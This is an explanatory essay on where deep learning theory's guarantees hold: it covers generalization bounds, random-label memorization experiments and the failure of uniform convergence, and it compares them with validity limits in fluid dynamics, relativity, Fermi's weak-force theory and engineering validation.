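# Where Deep Learning Theory Applies: The Limits of Validity of Its Guarantees

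## What does a guarantee in learning theory promise?

Deep learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that tries to explain and predict how neural networks behave. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The last layer produces the output, such as a label for the photograph. A network's depth is the number of layers it has, and a layer's width is the number of units in it.

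Training sets the weights. The programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a collection of examples, and lowers it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The learning rate controls the length of each step. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey that argues for a physics-like theory of the subject, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, and point out that none of these is hidden. Anyone who trains a network can record every weight at every step, but the parts of the system interact in ways too complicated to follow.

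People usually want to know how the network will do on new inputs. Training error is the share of mistakes on the examples used for training, test error is the share on fresh examples, and the difference between the two is the generalization gap. Most theorems about this gap assume that all the examples, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Consecutive frames of a video are not independent, and scans from a second hospital with a different machine come from a different distribution.

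### Theorems, limits and fitted laws

A guarantee is a statement that a network will behave in a certain way whenever a stated set of conditions holds. Much of what is called deep learning theory is looser than that. It helps to distinguish three kinds of claim, because "valid" means something different for each.

A theorem that bounds an error has the form "if these conditions hold, the error is at most this much". It is valid if its proof is correct, whatever experiments show. Experiments can only test whether a particular network meets the conditions and measure how far the actual error is below the bound.

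Other results describe an approximation that becomes exact in a limit, for instance as the width of the network goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues compare these results with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which describes real, finite amounts of gas well. Real networks are also finite, so even a rigorous result about the limit applies to them only approximately. The approximation is valid if the finite-size correction, the difference between the real network and the infinite one, is smaller than the error we can tolerate.

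Researchers also fit empirical laws to measurements. The best-known example is the scaling law, in which the final loss falls as a power of the computation, the data and the number of weights within one family of architectures. An empirical law's range of validity is the set of conditions under which it predicts new measurements to a stated tolerance. For now, researchers have to find this range by experiment too because, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of these power laws from the data and the architecture.

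Papers often mix these kinds of claim, sometimes within one argument. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the whole field, labels statements by their status (theorem, proof sketch, informal summary, empirical law). The difference matters most when a claim doesn't match what is measured. A worst-case bound can be a hundred times too high and still be true, while a prediction of average behavior, which is what most limits and fitted laws provide, can be too high or too low.

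### How a true theorem can be useless

A correctly proved theorem is always true, but it can still be no help with a given network, for any of three reasons. The network may not meet the theorem's conditions. It may meet them, but the bound may be vacuous, meaning true but higher than the maximum everybody already knew, such as a bound of 300% on an error rate that cannot exceed 100%. Or the theorem may be about a limit and give no estimate of the error at finite size.

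Unmet conditions are very common, and some are easy to miss. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) includes a table of every assumption in the paper and what it is used for. One is that the network's output must be a twice continuously differentiable function of its weights. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. It has a kink at zero, so strictly speaking these networks fail the condition. One theorem in the paper also needs a loss that is quadratic in the network's outputs, which includes squared error but not cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The table also records what still holds without this condition. With a quadratic loss, the movement of the outputs on the training data determines their movement on the test data. With other losses, it does so up to a remainder, which the theory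 still bounds.

*Learning In Practice* (2019) observes that many guarantees assume the weights can take any real value, while hardware works with floating-point numbers of 64, 32 or 16 bits. Every network in use therefore violates this assumption. The violation is usually harmless at 64 bits, but at 16 bits or fewer one has to argue that the guarantee still holds.

The missing error estimate is harder to notice, because a theorem about a limit looks complete. Suppose two properties of a network both approach their infinite-width values, one with an error of 1/width and the other with an error of 1/ln(width). Both theorems would read "converges as width goes to infinity". At a width of 1,000 the errors are 0.1% and 14%, and the larger error would fall to 1% only at a width of about 10⁴³. A milder version of this problem arises in practice. Engineers tune the learning rate on a small network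 and reuse it on a large one, using rules theorists derived from the infinite-width limit, and this works well. But Simon and colleagues concede that the theory is asymptotic and does not fully account for the success, which depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as the width grows.

### An unmet condition refutes nothing

A network may still perform well when a theorem's condition fails, because nearly all the conditions in these theorems are sufficient and few are necessary. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) explain in *Generalization in Deep Learning* that a typical bound has the form "p implies q", where p might be "the class of possible models is small" and q is "the generalization gap is small". When p is false, q may be either true or false.

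Kawaguchi and colleagues support this with a contrived example. Theorists often prove that a training method generalizes by showing that it is stable, meaning that changing one training example hardly changes the resulting model. The method in the example is a lookup table that returns a good model for one particular dataset and a useless one for any other. It is about as unstable as a method can be, yet its generalization gap on that one dataset is tiny. Stability is therefore not necessary for a small gap on a particular problem, and they show that the same is true of a small class of models, robustness, and flat minima (solutions where the loss changes little when the weights do).

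Learning theory does contain necessary conditions, but each applies only to a particular definition of learning. The classic theorem, which Zhao reproduces, is that a class of yes/no classifiers is learnable from examples if and only if its VC dimension is finite. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.) "Learnable" here means learnable whatever the distribution of the data. A class with infinite VC dimension must therefore do badly on some distribution, but that distribution may look nothing like photographs or English text.

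If a network does what a theorem predicts but violates the theorem's conditions, the theorem does not explain the network's behavior. The explanation is either something else or a theorem with weaker conditions that nobody has proved yet.

### A worked example

The simplest useful guarantee in the subject takes a few lines to derive. Fix a model, then test it on n fresh i.i.d. examples. Each example is either a mistake or not, so the measured error is an average of n independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such an average is far from its true value:

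P(measured and true error differ by ε or more) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted risk of being wrong, and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 held-out examples, ε is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured error. This margin does not depend on the architecture, the number of weights or how the network was trained.

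The catch is in the words "fix a model, then test it". Training does things in the other order, picking the model because it does well on the examples. If one person tosses a coin ten times and gets ten heads, that is surprising; if a thousand people do it, it is more likely than not that somebody gets ten heads, and it would be silly to credit that person with skill. For a class H containing |H| models, one therefore adds up the failure probabilities of all of them (the union bound), which multiplies the right-hand side by |H|. Solving again gives

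ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

This guarantee holds for every model in the class at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes the logarithmic term as the increase in the bound that comes from having to learn which model is best.

A class of neural networks contains finitely many models when the weights are stored on a computer. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) counts them. With b bits per weight, each weight has 2ᵇ possible values, so ln|H| is the number of weights times b times ln 2. For a million weights at 32 bits, this is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples and the same δ, ε is 14.9. The theorem then guarantees that training error and test error differ by at most about 1,500 percentage points, which is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more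 than 100.

Every condition holds here, since the class is finite, the architecture was fixed in advance, and the examples are i.i.d. by assumption. The statement is true but worthless, because two error rates can never differ by more than 100 points. Using 16-bit weights lowers the figure only to about 1,050 points. A guarantee of 10 points by this method would require 1.1 billion examples.

The one-model formula does not apply to the training data, because the model was chosen using those data. For 50,000 examples it would give a bound of only 0.6 points, but large networks can memorize randomly assigned labels, and with ten classes such a network has a training error near zero and a test error of about 90%. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses the formula on training data in its simulations, but only as a diagnostic, and checks empirically how often it holds.

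Training several networks and picking the one with the best score on a held-out validation set is a common case between one model and all models. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats this as the same problem with a much smaller class. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so adding more loosens it slowly. With a billion candidates and 10,000 validation examples, the formula above gives 3.5 points at δ = 0.05. Kawaguchi and colleagues get 6.94 points for the same numbers at δ = 0.1, using a different inequality and pessimistic constants. The set of candidates must not depend on the validation data. If the search reacts to validation scores, the count must include every model it could have reached, not just the ones it visited. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI research agents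 that consult one validation set repeatedly, and bounds the overfitting by the length of the description through which the validation data can influence the final model.

The 1,500 points come from counting weights, and a better measure can give a much smaller bound. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replaces the size of the class with the size of the compressed file needed to store the trained model. With 50,000 examples, such a bound drops below 100% once the file is smaller than roughly 18 kilobytes, whereas the raw weights take up 4 megabytes. For language models, which train on far more data, *Requential Coding* (2026) reports non-vacuous compression bounds that improve as the models get larger.

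### What rests on the answer

A held-out test gives a tight guarantee with little computation, but the rest of the theory still matters, mainly because the test can only evaluate a network that has already been trained. Before training, developers must choose a learning rate for a run that is too expensive to repeat, divide a budget between a larger network and more data, and predict the final loss. For these decisions they rely on hyperparameter transfer, which is based on a limit, and scaling laws, which are fitted to earlier runs. Nobody has proved the range over which either is valid. If a scaling law fails just beyond the largest run so far, developers will find out only after they have paid for a larger one.

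Safety is the other reason. Simon and colleagues argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and they hope that theory will supply the relevant variables. For now, much of the evidence consists of tests, and even a system that passes thousands of them may still fail often in heavy use. Suppose a system completes 10,000 independent trials without a dangerous output. With no observed failures, a one-sided version of the argument above bounds the true failure rate by ln(1/δ)/n, which is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to 300 dangerous outputs daily. The bound also assumes that requests come from the same distribution as the trials, which is not the case when people deliberately seek dangerous outputs.

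## How do the physical sciences mark the limits of their laws?

Physicists and engineers routinely rely on laws they know are wrong under some conditions. This rarely causes trouble, because they usually know which conditions those are and roughly how large the error is. Simon and colleagues want deep learning theory to adopt the same habit, and they point out that students of a physical science learn its limits together with its laws. In the simplest cases, a single number marks the limit of a law's validity.

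### When a gas behaves like a fluid

Engineers calculate how air flows with the Navier–Stokes equations, which treat air as a continuous substance with a pressure, a temperature and a velocity at every point. Air actually consists of separate molecules, but they collide so often that their average behavior is usually smooth. The average distance a molecule travels between collisions is the mean free path, λ. In air at room temperature and one atmosphere, it is about 68 nanometers. The Knudsen number compares this distance with the size of the system, for instance the height H of a channel:

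Kn = λ / H

In a channel 1 mm high, Kn is 0.000068, and a molecule collides with others thousands of times while crossing the channel. In a channel 100 nm high, Kn is 0.68, and a molecule's next collision is about as likely to be with a wall as with another molecule. The fluid equations work very well in the larger channel but fail in the smaller one, even though the gas and its pressure are the same.

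*Wetted-Area Minimum and Inlet-Outlet Reciprocity in Optimal Manifolds of Rarefied Gas Flows* (2025) gives the conventional bands:

| Knudsen number | Regime | What happens to the fluid description |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.001 | continuum | Navier–Stokes works, with the gas at rest where it touches the wall |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | slip | Navier–Stokes works, but the gas slides along the wall and its temperature jumps there |
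| 0.1 to 10 | transition | Navier–Stokes fails |
| above 10 | free molecular | molecules hit the walls and hardly ever each other |

These boundaries are conventions. *Numerical modelling of microchannel gas flows in the transition flow regime* (2016) calls the classification empirical, and *Numerical study on thermal transpiration flows through a rectangular channel* (2017) puts the end of the continuum regime at 0.01, ten times higher. A short calculation shows why both choices are reasonable. The simplest model of slip, due to Maxwell, assumes that the gas next to the wall moves at a speed of λ times the velocity gradient there. For gas that a pressure difference drives between two parallel plates, this gives

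flow with slip = flow without slip × (1 + 6 Kn)

Ignoring slip therefore causes an error of 0.6% at Kn = 0.001 and 6% at Kn = 0.01. A calculation that needs 1% accuracy can ignore slip only up to near Kn = 0.001, while one that tolerates a 10% error can ignore it somewhat past Kn = 0.01. The correction for slip is 0.04% in the 1 mm channel. In the 100 nm channel it would be about 400%, and we have no reason to trust it there because it would be four times as large as the quantity it corrects.

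The slip model's limit comes from the gas near the walls. *Pressure Drop and Flow development in the Entrance Region of Micro-Channels* (2017) explains that the Navier–Stokes equations still govern the gas outside a layer about one mean free path thick along each wall. At Kn = 0.1, the two layers take up a fifth of the channel. At Kn = 0.68, they would overlap, leaving no gas in the middle that the equations govern. Physicists then use the Boltzmann equation, which describes how the molecules' velocities are distributed and holds in all four regimes.

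Experiments on flow through a channel also show the failure. Without slip at the walls, the fluid equations predict that the suitably normalized flow keeps falling as Kn rises, but the measured flow reaches a minimum near Kn = 1 and then rises again.

Because Kn is a ratio, a test in one system can provide evidence about another. At a thousandth of an atmosphere, the mean free path is about 68 micrometers, so a 1 mm channel has a Kn of 0.068, the same as a 1-micrometer channel at atmospheric pressure. Experimenters can therefore use a channel large enough to see to study flow through a microscopic device, provided the walls and temperatures are comparable.

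The Reynolds number is the ratio of a fluid's inertia to its internal friction, calculated as density × speed × size / viscosity. Flow through a pipe is usually smooth when this number is below about 2,000 and turbulent when it is above about 4,000. The Navier–Stokes equations hold in both cases, so this is a different kind of boundary from the one the Knudsen number marks. For smooth flow, the equations lead to a simpler law, in which the pressure needed to push the fluid is proportional to its speed, and this law fails when the flow is turbulent. For water moving at 1 m/s through a smooth pipe 2 cm wide, the Reynolds number is 20,000, and the simpler law underestimates the pressure by a factor of about eight.

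The Reynolds number alone does not determine whether a flow is smooth or turbulent. With very smooth pipes and very still water at the inlet, experimenters have prevented turbulence up to a Reynolds number of about 100,000. Between 2,000 and 100,000, one also has to know how much the flow is disturbed, so the familiar threshold of 2,000 is a rule for ordinary pipes.

### Newtonian energy at high speed

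Newtonian mechanics is the textbook example of a law with a known error. Newton's kinetic energy is ½mv². In special relativity it is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Expanding γ in powers of v/c and dividing by Newton's formula gives

relativistic energy / Newtonian energy = 1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …

The control parameter is v/c, and the leading error is ¾(v/c)². The table shows how far the relativistic energy exceeds the Newtonian one, with this estimate first and the exact value second.

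| Speed | Excess from first correction | Excess from first two corrections | True excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 c | 0.75% | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| 0.5 c | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| 0.9 c | 61% | 102% | 220% |

At a tenth of the speed of light, the error estimate is almost exact. It is noticeably too small at half the speed of light, and too small by more than a factor of three at nine tenths. An error estimate of this kind is least accurate where the error is largest, so a correction of 19% should be read as a sign that the expansion is starting to fail, not as the size of the error. The first two corrections are enough to show the problem, because the second is less than 1% of the first at 0.1 c, 21% at 0.5 c and 68% at 0.9 c.

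Whether v/c is small enough depends on what the calculation is for. For a space station in low orbit, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is off by about half a part in a billion, which nobody needs to correct for. GPS satellites move more slowly than that, and their motion slows their clocks by less than one part in ten billion. But over a day this adds up to 7 microseconds. Light travels 2 km in that time, so a navigation system that ignored the effect would soon be too inaccurate to use.

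Physicists have also tested Newtonian mechanics where it should fail. In 1964 William Bertozzi fired electrons down a tube and timed them. By Newton's formula, an electron with a kinetic energy of 0.5 MeV should move at 1.4 times the speed of light. Bertozzi measured about 0.87 times the speed of light, close to the relativistic prediction. Adding more energy brought the electrons closer to the speed of light but never past it.

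### A theory with a built-in cutoff

Physicists needed relativity to find the error in Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv². The formula itself shows no sign of failing at high speed, since it gives an ordinary, finite number even at twice the speed of light. For some other theories, physicists can calculate where the theory must break down before anyone knows what will replace it.

Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak force, which he published in 1934 to explain radioactive beta decay, is the standard example. Fermi assumed that the four particles involved (a neutron, a proton, an electron and a neutrino) interact at a single point, with a strength given by one measured constant, G_F. This constant is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV², where one GeV is a little more than the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Because probabilities have no units, the probability of an interaction at a high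 collision energy E must depend on the unitless combination G_F·E². The calculated probability grows with energy and exceeds 100% once G_F·E² is around 1. *Bottoms Up* (2022), a philosophical study of such theories, calculates that this happens near E = 1/√G_F, or about 300 GeV, while *Probing New Physics* gives 600 GeV. The exact figure depends on the criterion, but either way the theory cannot be right at a few thousand GeV.

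Physicists now call this an effective theory, meaning one that they use only below some energy, the cutoff, without claiming to know what happens above it. The theory that replaced Fermi's has no contact at a point. The particles exchange another particle, the W boson, with a mass of about 80 GeV. If m is this mass and p is the momentum the W carries (in the same units), the strength of the interaction is Fermi's value multiplied by

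1 / (1 − p²/m²) = 1 + p²/m² + …

In the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, p is at most 0.1 GeV and the correction is below two parts in a million. The correction grows to 1% at 8 GeV. At 40 GeV, the first correction is 25% and the exact one is 33%, so the first correction is too small, as it is for Newtonian energy at half the speed of light. In scattering, p² is negative, so the factor weakens the interaction. The likelihood of a collision between a neutrino and an electron therefore levels off as energy increases instead of continuing to rise. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) describes the W mass as the natural cutoff for this reason.

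Fermi's theory thus became inaccurate well below 300 GeV. *Bottoms Up* explains that nobody could have determined the true scale from G_F alone, because the constant depends on both the mass of the W and how strongly the W interacts with other particles. A light W with a weak coupling gives the same G_F as a heavy W with a strong one, so 300 GeV was only an upper limit on the theory's range of validity.

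For some quantities the range was smaller still. Small higher-order effects in Fermi's theory depend on the cutoff, and a high cutoff would have made certain rare processes involving particles called kaons much more common than experiments showed they could be. According to *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* (2025), a history of modern particle physics, these null results implied a cutoff of only 2–3 GeV. The theory was missing a particle at that energy, the charm quark, which experimenters found in 1974. The range of validity of Fermi's theory therefore depended on the quantity being predicted. It was accurate to a few parts in a million for muon decay at a time when it already needed amending for kaons.

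Physicists now treat the Standard Model, their best current theory of particles, as an effective theory too. They add every correction that its symmetries allow, each divided by a power of an unknown energy scale. *Bottoms Up* counts 2,499 such terms at the lowest order that matters for the Large Hadron Collider. As with G_F, experiments limit only combinations of the unknown scale and couplings, so physicists must assume something about the couplings to turn these limits into a range of validity. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) applies the idea to deep learning, treating the ratio of a network's depth to its width as the cutoff of an effective theory.

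### What does it mean to know a law's limits?

Philosophers of science disagree about what scientists know when they know a law and its limits, and the cases above help us judge their accounts.

Rohrlich and Hardin (1983), in *Established Theories*, define an established theory as a mature one with known validity limits. A later theory does not refute it, because those limits already exclude the conditions in which the established theory fails. They also argue that "approximately true" becomes a quantitative claim once the limits are known. On this account, the successor normally fixes the limits. This requires the successor to reproduce the older theory's successes, a requirement the philosopher Heinz Post called the general correspondence principle. Hartmann summarizes the principle as saying that any acceptable new theory should explain the well-confirmed part of its predecessor.

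Newtonian mechanics fits this account fully, since the correction ¾(v/c)² comes from relativity. The fluid equations fit too, because physicists can derive them from the Boltzmann equation. Fermi's theory fits only in part. Physicists knew it had an upper energy limit long before they had a successor, although they needed the successor to get the figure of 80 GeV. The account is least helpful for laws with no known successor, such as the fitted scaling laws in deep learning.

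Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought that the best theories of physics are "closed", meaning that their concepts and axioms fit together so tightly that small changes cannot improve them. He held that such a theory stays correct permanently wherever its concepts apply, and that physicists need a new theory elsewhere. *Werner Heisenberg's Position on a Hypothetical Conception of Science* (2009) credits this idea with helping to change the view of established theories from universally valid to valid within limits. Paul Dirac disagreed with Heisenberg for decades and regarded physical theories as open to continual revision, as Bokulich recounts in *Open or Closed?* (2004).

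Most of these cases support Dirac's view. A small repair to Newton's formula, adding ¾(v/c)², works well at a tenth of the speed of light. Adding slip at the walls extends the fluid equations from Kn = 0.001 to about 0.1. Heisenberg's view fits the free molecular regime better, because no repair of the fluid equations helps there and physicists have to describe the gas in different terms. But his criterion, "correct wherever its concepts apply", gives no error estimate. Speed and kinetic energy are still meaningful at 0.1 c, yet Newton's formula is off by 0.75%.

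In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright argues that fundamental laws describe highly idealized objects in models, not reality. She writes that, unlike the generalizations of biology, the laws of physics "are not even true for the most part, or approximately true". Adding the condition "other things being equal" can make a law true, but she notes that the law then covers only the few cases in which the conditions are right.

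This looks wrong for Newton's energy formula, which is approximately true at everyday speeds, with the errors given in the table above. But Cartwright has a good reply, which is that the error estimate also comes from a model. The estimate assumes a single body whose speed is known, and it covers only the error from ignoring relativity. Cartwright later used the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blowing about a city square. At 10 m/s, the relativistic correction to the note's energy is less than one part in 10¹⁵, but nobody can calculate where the note will land.

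Hoefer defends universal laws against Cartwright, arguing that physics, past and present, provides strong evidence for them. On this view, Newton's laws (with tiny corrections) do govern the banknote, and we simply cannot measure and compute everything the wind does. The dispute matters less for a range of validity than one might expect, because whether the laws fail for the banknote or merely cannot be applied to it, a small control parameter shows only that one source of error is small, not that the prediction is accurate.

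John Norton's distinction is the most useful of the four for theories that rely on infinite limits. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, calls an inexact description of a system an approximation. An idealization is a second system, real or imagined, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. One of his examples is a body of unit mass falling through a thin medium with friction coefficient k. Its speed after a time t is

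v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − ½gkt² + …

For a body falling from rest through air, with drag proportional to its speed, the formula v = gt is an approximation with a relative error of about kt/2, where k is the drag coefficient divided by the body's mass. A body falling in a vacuum is an idealization, a simpler system that v = gt describes exactly. Both give the same formula here, and kt is the control parameter for its error. If k is 0.1 per second, the formula is about 5% too high after one second.

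They can also lead to different answers. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder, for which the ratio is 2. Using the infinite cylinder as a model of a very long ellipsoid therefore gives a ratio about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer does not remove the error. In other cases no infinite system exists. As a sphere grows, its ratio of area to volume approaches zero, but there is no infinitely large sphere that could have that ratio. Norton finds a similar problem in physics, where a finite chain of masses and springs always conserves energy but an infinite chain can start moving by itself.

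Fermi's theory seems to be an approximation without an idealization. Its formulas are accurate to parts per million in muon decay, but no consistent world could contain its point-like interaction at all energies, because some probabilities would exceed 100%. The practical lesson for deep learning is that a theorist who calculates a property of an infinitely wide neural network also has to show that large finite networks approach that value.

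### Validation in engineering

Engineers who simulate aircraft or nuclear reactors have to decide whether to trust a particular program for a particular design before this debate is settled. They also have to deal with many sources of error at once.

Engineers check a computer simulation in two steps. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, for instance by repeating a calculation on a finer grid. Validation compares the results with experiments to see whether the equations describe the real system accurately enough for the intended use. William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, who worked on both at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, distinguish two sets of conditions. The validation domain covers the conditions under which somebody has compared the model with experiments, and the application domain covers those under which people want to use it.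 If the application domain lies inside the validation domain, engineers only have to interpolate between tests. If the two overlap only in part or not at all, the prediction depends on an argument that nothing important changes between the tested conditions and the intended ones.

The US National Research Council took a similar position in its 2012 report on the reliability of complex models. Validation gives direct information only about the conditions that the observations cover, and it applies only to particular quantities at a stated accuracy. A simulation that predicts the lift of a wing to within 1% may be much worse at predicting where the air flow separates from the wing, so a claim that a model is validated is incomplete unless it specifies the quantities, accuracy and conditions.

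Dimensionless numbers make the validation domain larger than it looks, because a test at one size can stand in for a use at another. This is harder when several of these control parameters matter. Suppose engineers test a one-tenth scale model of a car that will drive at 30 m/s. To get the same Reynolds number in ordinary air, they have to blow air past the model at 300 m/s. This is close to the speed of sound, where air compresses in ways it doesn't around the real car. Matching the Reynolds number therefore changes the Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound), and the engineers have to accept a mismatch or pay for a pressurized tunnel.

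The number of tests needed also grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten independent parameters, testing every combination of only a low and a high value for each takes 1,024 experiments. Real validation domains therefore have many gaps, and engineers need theory to judge which untested conditions they can safely make predictions for.

### What a range of validity should contain

Judging by these cases, a well-stated range of validity has four parts:

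- a control parameter that users can calculate before they rely on the law, such as Kn or v/c;
- an estimate of the error in terms of that parameter, such as 6 Kn or ¾(v/c)², with some way to tell when the estimate itself is failing;
- a known form of failure, so that users can recognize it when it happens, such as more flow than the fluid equations predict or probabilities above 100%;
- tests on both sides of the boundary, since agreement on the near side alone cannot show where the boundary is. For Fermi's theory these took about sixty years, until the HERA collider in Hamburg reached energies at which the W boson visibly weakened the interaction.

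## When do generalization bounds say anything about real networks?

A generalization bound, like the error estimates physicists attach to their laws, gives the largest possible generalization gap in terms of quantities one can calculate. Counting weights gave a useless limit of 1,500 percentage points, but theorists had long hoped that a better measure of a network's complexity would give a useful one. In 2016, a simple experiment showed that a large group of these measures could not provide a useful limit.

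### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Random labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so there was nothing to learn, and one might expect training to stall. Instead the networks memorized the labels, and training took only a few times longer. These are the accuracies without any regularization (extra measures against overfitting):

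| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after real labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.7 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| one hidden layer of 512 units | 1.2 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

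On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks could also fit images made of pure noise. Regularization does not account for the good results on real labels, because the Inception network's best test accuracy was 89.31% with regularization and only 3.6 points lower without it.

Any bound that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples has the same value for real and random labels. The Inception network's gap on random labels is about 90 points, so a correct bound of this kind must be at least that large for real labels too, where the gap is 14. This applies to bounds based on the VC dimension or on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels and is close to its maximum here. It also applies to bounds based on uniform stability, a strict form of stability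 whose definition ignores how the labels relate to the inputs.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why gradient descent does not reach only a small, simple part of the class. If it did, training and true error would be close on random labels too. The true error there is 90%, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was almost zero.

Memorizing training labels doesn't take a very large network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights. The construction projects each image onto a line, giving it a distinct number, and assigns it a unit that switches on just below that number. Setting the output weights in order, from the lowest number to the highest, then fits one label at a time without changing the outputs for earlier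 images.

The experiment doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the weights that training finds. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that the trained network, the training set and the data distribution determine the generalization gap, regardless of the class the network came from. Theorists therefore turned to properties of the trained weights.

### Bounds that depend on the trained weights

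Three properties appear in most of these bounds. The margin on an example is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a layer's weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The distance from initialization is how far training has moved the weights from their random starting values.

A network with small spectral norms and large margins cannot change its answer when its input or weights change slightly, and this makes it simple in a useful sense. A bound by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues has the form

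error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + C

where, up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

C = (B·d·√h / (γ·√n)) × ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖···‖W_d‖ × √( Σ ‖W_k − Z_k‖_F² / ‖W_k‖² )

Here B is the largest norm of any input, d the depth, h the width, n the number of training examples, and Z_k the initial weights of layer k. The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries. Memorizing random labels should require larger weights or smaller margins, so C can differ between real and random labels.

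The values of these bounds are far above 100% for networks of practical size. But a bound that is a thousand times too large could still help to explain generalization if it rose and fell with the actual gap. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on training sets of different sizes n, each time until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^−0.43. The distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4, the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the test error by a factor of 2.7 but increases the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 or more.

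These exponents roughly fit the formula. If the five layers share the growth of the product equally, each spectral norm grows as n^0.2. The distance divided by a spectral norm then grows as n^0.2, and C grows as n^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5) = n^0.7. The weights grow too fast for the √n in the denominator to make the bound shrink.

Nagarajan and Kolter used a batch size of one, so the network took a training step after each example. They report that the bounds behave better with larger batches, so the wrong trend is not universal. They also tried measuring distances from a better reference point than the initialization. But two networks that start from the same weights and train on different samples end up far apart, and this distance also grows with n, so no common reference point would remove the problem. Another possible cause was that large margins occur only close to the training examples, but *Explaining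 generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence for this.

### A classifier that generalizes while its bound fails

All these bounds use uniform convergence, which requires training error and true error to be close for every model in a class at once. To show that the method itself can fail, Nagarajan and Kolter construct a classification problem simple enough to work out by hand.

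Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of D independent Gaussian numbers, where D is much larger than n. Each has mean zero and variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise part is close to 32.

The classifier is linear, so it multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and predicts the sign of the sum. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example. The weights on the signal part are then 2nu, and the weights on the noise part are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

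- On a new example, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y. The stored noise has nothing to do with the new noise, so their product is a random number with mean zero and a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this is about 1, and the classifier is wrong about four times in 100,000.
- On a training example, the signal again contributes 4y. But the stored noise includes this example's own noise, which contributes about 32y. The output is about 36y, which is correct.
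- On a training example with its noise reversed (multiplied by −1), the output is about 4y − 32y = −28y, which is wrong. This happens for every training example.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as likely as the original one. Suppose a uniform convergence bound holds for 95% of possible training sets. At most 5% of training sets are exceptions, and at most another 5% have a reversed version that is an exception. For the remaining 90% or more, the bound also holds when we measure the error of the classifier trained on the original set on the reversed set. That measured error is 100% and the true error is almost zero, so the bound on the gap between them must be nearly 100 percentage points.

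Using a smaller class of classifiers doesn't help. Nagarajan and Kolter use the smallest class possible, containing only the classifiers that the learning algorithm produces from the allowed training sets. Even if every classifier in this class has a true error below ε, the uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

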